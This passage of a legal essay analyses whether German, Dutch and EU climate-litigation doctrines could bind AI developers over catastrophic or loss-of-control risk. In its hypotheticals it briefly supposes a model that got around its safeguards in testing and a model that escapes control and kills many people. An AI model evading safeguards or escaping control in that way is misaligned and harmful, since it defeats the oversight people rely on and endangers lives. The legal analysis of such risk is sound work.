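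A more basic problem is that the court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. A request for another advisory opinion is more realistic. The General Assembly, which has already requested opinions on nuclear weapons and climate change, could ask what states must do about the risk of extinction or loss of control, and no state could veto the request. The judges would need evidence, but the UN's scientific panel on AI could not give them findings as settled as those the IPCC supplied on climate. The judges would also need time; the climate opinion came almost 28 months after it was requested.

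## From duties of states to duties of companies

The climate judgments and the 2025 advisory opinions concern the duties of states, but private companies build most of the advanced AI systems. A claimant could ask a government to regulate those companies, which may take years, or sue one of them directly. Climate campaigners have sued two carmakers, an oil company and an electricity producer. None of these suits has yet produced a lasting order against a company. But the courts raised different objections, some of which would matter less for AI.

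### A carbon budget for a carmaker

Three directors of Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, acting as private individuals, sued BMW and Mercedes-Benz to apply the reasoning of *Neubauer* to companies. They argued that if a carmaker caused too many emissions, parliament would later have to pass drastic laws to compensate, restricting how the claimants heat their homes, travel and visit their families. They relied on the general right of personality, which protects the basic conditions of a self-determined life and which Germans can enforce against each other as well as against the state.

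The judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof (2026), Germany's highest civil court, describes the carbon budget the claimants calculated for Mercedes. The company would have to stop selling new combustion cars once those it had sold since the start of 2022 had emitted 516 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. After October 2030 it could sell them only if they added nothing to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. By the claimants' figures, Mercedes made 2.71 percent of the world's car sales in 2019, and cars caused 7.42 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Multiplying the two gives the company about 0.2 percent of those emissions.

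Both suits failed on appeal in late 2023. In *OLG München, Endurteil v. 12.10.2023* (2023), the Munich appeal court found that BMW had no civil duty beyond the statutory rules. The Stuttgart court reasoned that Mercedes complied with EU emission limits and that the claimants could not demand more from a company than from the state.

On 23 March 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed both cases. It thought the right of personality probably covered the restrictions the claimants feared. But an advance interference-like effect requires a binding budget, because an emission today legally forces a restriction later only if there is one. Such a budget exists for the world and for Germany as a whole, but Parliament has not divided Germany's budget among the federal states, sectors of the economy or companies. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether such an effect could ever arise between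 private parties.

The judges also held that parliament, not Mercedes, would be responsible for any drastic laws. A company that contributes only indirectly to someone else's interference is liable only if it has broken a duty of its own. German law requires anyone who creates a danger to take reasonable precautions. Obeying the statutory rules does not always satisfy this duty, but it does if the rules address exactly that danger and the facts of the individual case make no real difference. The EU had set its limits for new cars with the Paris goals in mind, so a court order to stop earlier would have undercut that decision.

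ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, objects in its *Q&A BGH Verbrenner-Aus Klimaklagen* that the EU limits are relative and put no ceiling on a company's total emissions, so they cannot fully determine what it owes. This seems right, since a carmaker that doubles its sales can roughly double its emissions without breaking the limits. The lawmakers' decision was also less stable than the judgment suggests. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Court rejects additional climate responsibilities German carmakers beyond existing legislation*, the German government played a key role in weakening the planned end of new combustion cars after 2035. More broadly, the judges worried that a civil trial between two parties is a poor place to divide the burden of cutting emissions among a whole society. Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) describes the result as remarkably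 restrained.

No court has tested this reasoning on AI, so applying it there is an inference. A suit claiming that an AI company's recklessness will force the state to impose emergency controls would fail because AI does not have even a national budget to divide among companies. The argument about existing rules is less of an obstacle. The facts of the case hardly mattered because one new combustion car is much like another. If a company released an AI model even though it had got around its safeguards in testing, those facts would matter a great deal, and compliance with general rules might not protect the company.

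The claimant would also have to ask for something specific. Some of the alternative requests against Mercedes were inadmissible because they would have required the company to avoid anything that stood in the way of climate neutrality. The judges pointed out that Mercedes could stop selling combustion cars at once and still not be sure it had complied. An order never to lose control of AI would have the same defect, but a court could enforce an order not to publish the weights of a named model.

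### A duty of care without a number

In 2021 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, won a ruling from the district court in The Hague that ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The judges relied on the duty of care in Dutch civil law, an unwritten standard of how people and companies should behave towards others, and used human rights to work out what it required. The claimants therefore did not have to show that human rights bind companies directly, or that parliament had given Shell an emissions budget.

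The order also covered the emissions of Shell's customers, such as drivers who burn its petrol. These emissions make up around 90 percent of the total, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

In November 2024 the court of appeal overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but could not determine by what percentage. Climate science shows how fast the world must cut emissions, but it is much less clear how much one oil company must cut. The judges also doubted that an order about customers' emissions would help, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and other traders would sell it instead.

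Shell (2026) says that the court rejected all of Milieudefensie's claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) says that Shell already has a duty to cut its emissions. Both statements are correct. Milieudefensie appealed because it considers a duty without a target too weak to bind anyone.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. It decides only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, and does not re-examine the facts. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected the advocate general, who advises the court, to give an opinion in late 2026 or early 2027, and the judgment to follow in the second or third quarter of 2027. NL Times' *New lawsuit against Shell as oil and gas giant takes step* (2026) reported that Milieudefensie has filed another suit over Shell's plans to produce more natural gas.

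The duty of care is probably the easiest argument from the three sets of suits to apply to AI, although this too is an inference. It does not depend on an environmental article in the constitution, and a judge could hold that a careful developer, bearing in mind the right to life, must guard against losing control of its systems. The missing number would again be a problem if the claimant asked the court to set a maximum probability of disaster. She could instead ask for specific precautions that other careful developers already take, such as outside testing before release, because a judge can compare companies' conduct without knowing how likely extinction is.

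### A house below a glacial lake

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued the German electricity company RWE for 17,000 euros towards flood defences, as AFP reported on Terra Daily. A study had attributed 0.47 percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE. By the time of the judgment, the figure was 0.38 percent, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

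He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets an owner act against someone who threatens to damage their property. Neighbours typically use it against each other. A court in Essen dismissed the suit in 2016, but the appeal court in Hamm decided to hear evidence, and in May 2022 there was a site visit in Peru.

The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025) held on 28 May that the law does not rule out an emitter's liability for this kind of distant, long-term damage, and it rejected most of RWE's defences. Slaughter and May's *German court dismisses landmark climate case against energy company* explains that neither the distance to Peru nor the company's operating permits protected it, and that the judges dismissed the objection that they were making climate policy. The Bundestag's *Klimaklage gegen RWE* adds that the judges thought RWE could have known in the 1960s that its emissions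 would warm the planet. In their view, liability depended on whether the threatened damage was unlawful, not on whether running the power stations was, and they openly disagreed with the appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart on that point.

Lliuya lost because the flood was too unlikely. The court's experts put the probability that a flood wave would reach his house in the next 30 years at 1 percent. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that even then the water would rise no higher than 20 centimetres and would not damage the house. Lliuya's own expert objected that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake and that this raised the probability to 10 or even 20 percent, but the judges followed the court's experts.

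If the risk is the same every year, 1 percent over 30 years is about one in 3,000 a year. It is easy to see why a court would let a homeowner bear that risk when the harm is 20 centimetres of water in the house. The collider rule lowers the threshold as the possible harm grows, so it could not allow a 1 percent chance over 30 years that everyone will die.

But the collider rule concerns the state's duty to protect life, whereas the Hamm judges applied private property law. A claimant against an AI company would have to persuade a civil court to lower its threshold for extreme harm, as the collider rule does. The Bundesgerichtshof called the requirements for a preventive order traditionally strict and left open whether the reasoning behind *Neubauer* justified relaxing them.

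The evidence would also be harder to assess in an AI case. Experts could model the lake and the slope above it, but their estimates still differed by a factor of up to 20. Experts on AI have nothing comparable to model, which would most disadvantage a claimant who has to prove a serious threat.

The Hamm ruling's value as a precedent is also uncertain. The judges allowed no further appeal, so the highest civil court never reviewed their reasoning. That court's later judgment on carmakers did not overrule the Hamm ruling, because the harm in that case would have come from future laws, not a flood. But the court's view that complying with targeted rules can be enough might help a company like RWE in a future case.

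Parliaments can also close this route. In August 2026 New Zealand became the first country to pass a law that comprehensively excludes civil liability for contributing to climate harm, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). A country that wanted to protect its AI industry could pass a similar law, although a claimant in Europe might then complain that the state had failed to protect her.

### What the EU left of its due diligence law

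Legislators can also create duties for companies. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to look for and prevent harm to human rights and the environment in their business. The EU cut the directive back in February 2026, before any company had to comply.

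An EU company is now in scope only if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above 1.5 billion euros, up from the original 1,000 employees and 450 million euros. For a non-EU company, only turnover within the EU counts, with the same threshold of 1.5 billion. Separate rules apply to corporate groups and franchises, and a company must meet the conditions for two years in a row. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus*, the research group SOMO counted 2,907 qualifying companies in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU.

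The thresholds have a strange effect on AI developers, which can earn a lot of money with few employees. A European developer with 3,000 staff and sales of 4 billion euros is out of scope, while an American rival of the same size is in scope if it earns 2 billion of that in the EU.

The EU also deleted Article 22, which required companies to adopt plans to align their business with the Paris climate goals. This was the part of the directive closest to *Neubauer*, in which the judges demanded a timetable. The claimants in the Mercedes case had asked for such a plan as a fallback. When the Bundesgerichtshof refused, it mentioned Article 22 as a duty that Germany had not yet put into national law, although the deletion had taken effect five days earlier.

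The EU no longer has a common rule on when a company must pay damages, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). That now depends on national law, and the directive guarantees only that people who win their cases receive full compensation. Member states may fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Member states must pass the necessary laws by July 2028 and apply them from July 2029.

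### An AI developer with a disputed risk

Suppose an American developer with annual EU sales of 2 billion euros is about to release a model in 2030. Its safety team thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model will escape control and kill a great many people. Management and several outside experts consider this risk negligible. No authority has applied the directive to such a case, so what follows is an inference from its text.

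The directive defines an "adverse human rights impact" as "an impact on persons" that results from "an abuse of one of the human rights listed" in its annex. Abuse of an unlisted right can also count if it meets extra conditions.

Companies must prevent potential impacts as well as actual ones, so the developer could not object that nobody has died yet. The climate judgments support this rule by showing that a duty can exist now even though the harm is years away, and that waiting is least acceptable where nobody can correct the result later. Under the directive, severity depends partly on how many people are affected and whether the harm is irreversible, so extinction would be the most severe impact possible.

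The word "abuse" is harder to apply. The annex lists the right to life first and refers to the ban on arbitrary killing in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It gives the example of security guards who cause a death because the company failed to instruct or control them. A lawyer could compare AI agents with those guards, and the comparison is good if the developer ignored failed tests or switched off its monitoring. But if the developer took every known precaution and a 1 percent risk remained, it would be hard to call the release an abuse of anyone's right to life. The climate judgments cannot resolve this difficulty because they concern states that planned too little, and a state can fail in its duty to protect people without any company having abused their rights.

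Loss of control without deaths fits even less well. The right to take part in public affairs is not on the list, but it is in the Covenant, which the annex names among its treaties, so the extra conditions would apply. The claimant would have to show that a company is capable of abusing this right, that the abuse "directly impairs" a protected interest, and that the developer could reasonably have foreseen the risk. The safety team's estimate would help with the last condition. It is doubtful that the claimant could meet the other two, because people normally hold this right against the state.

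The definition requires an impact on persons, but nobody has to name them. Anybody with objective reasons to think that a company is breaking the rules can report it to the supervisory authority, which is much easier than qualifying as a victim before the European Court of Human Rights. Access to the courts is more restricted. Only people with a legitimate interest under national law can challenge the authority if it does nothing, and compensation goes to particular people who have suffered damage, so nobody would be left to receive it after an extinction. The directive still requires member states to let claimants seek injunctions, but it is unclear how far that helps a person whose only connection with the developer is a risk of death that everyone shares. The climate judgments offer little help here, because the court in *KlimaSeniorinnen* held that the individual applicants did not qualify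 as victims.

Article 8 creates a further difficulty when the probability of harm is small. A company first scans its business for the areas where impacts are "most likely to occur and to be most severe", and examines only those in depth. A catastrophe with a 1 percent probability is extremely severe but not especially likely, so the developer might instead examine biased hiring software, which is far more likely to harm somebody. The collider rule would favor examining the catastrophic risk. An authority could read the directive the same way, since it requires measures in proportion to both severity and likelihood, but the text does not compel this reading.

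Whether the directive applies also depends on who causes the disaster. It covers the developer's own operations, which would include training the model and probably running it on its own servers. Among business partners further down the chain, it covers only those who distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A customer who uses the model to design a pathogen is therefore outside it, much as drivers who burn Shell's petrol are outside Shell's operations. The developer would still have to consider whether its own design choices made such misuse easy, because the directive includes design changes among the possible precautions.

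If the authority did find a breach, it could fine the developer and order it to end the breach. It must be able to take emergency measures, but only where there is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". The neighbours of the Swiss nuclear plants lost because they could not prove that the danger was imminent, and the developer's critics would struggle to prove this before the release.

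The directive is more useful for making the developer deal with the risk openly. If the first scan identified the risk, the company would have to assess it in depth and consult the people who might be directly affected. Where it cannot consult them effectively, as with eight billion people, it must also consult experts. It might have to adopt a prevention plan with clear deadlines, so the directive still contains something like a timetable despite the deletion of Article 22. The company would have to repeat the assessment whenever it had reasonable grounds to think new risks had arisen, which for an AI developer could mean with every new model.
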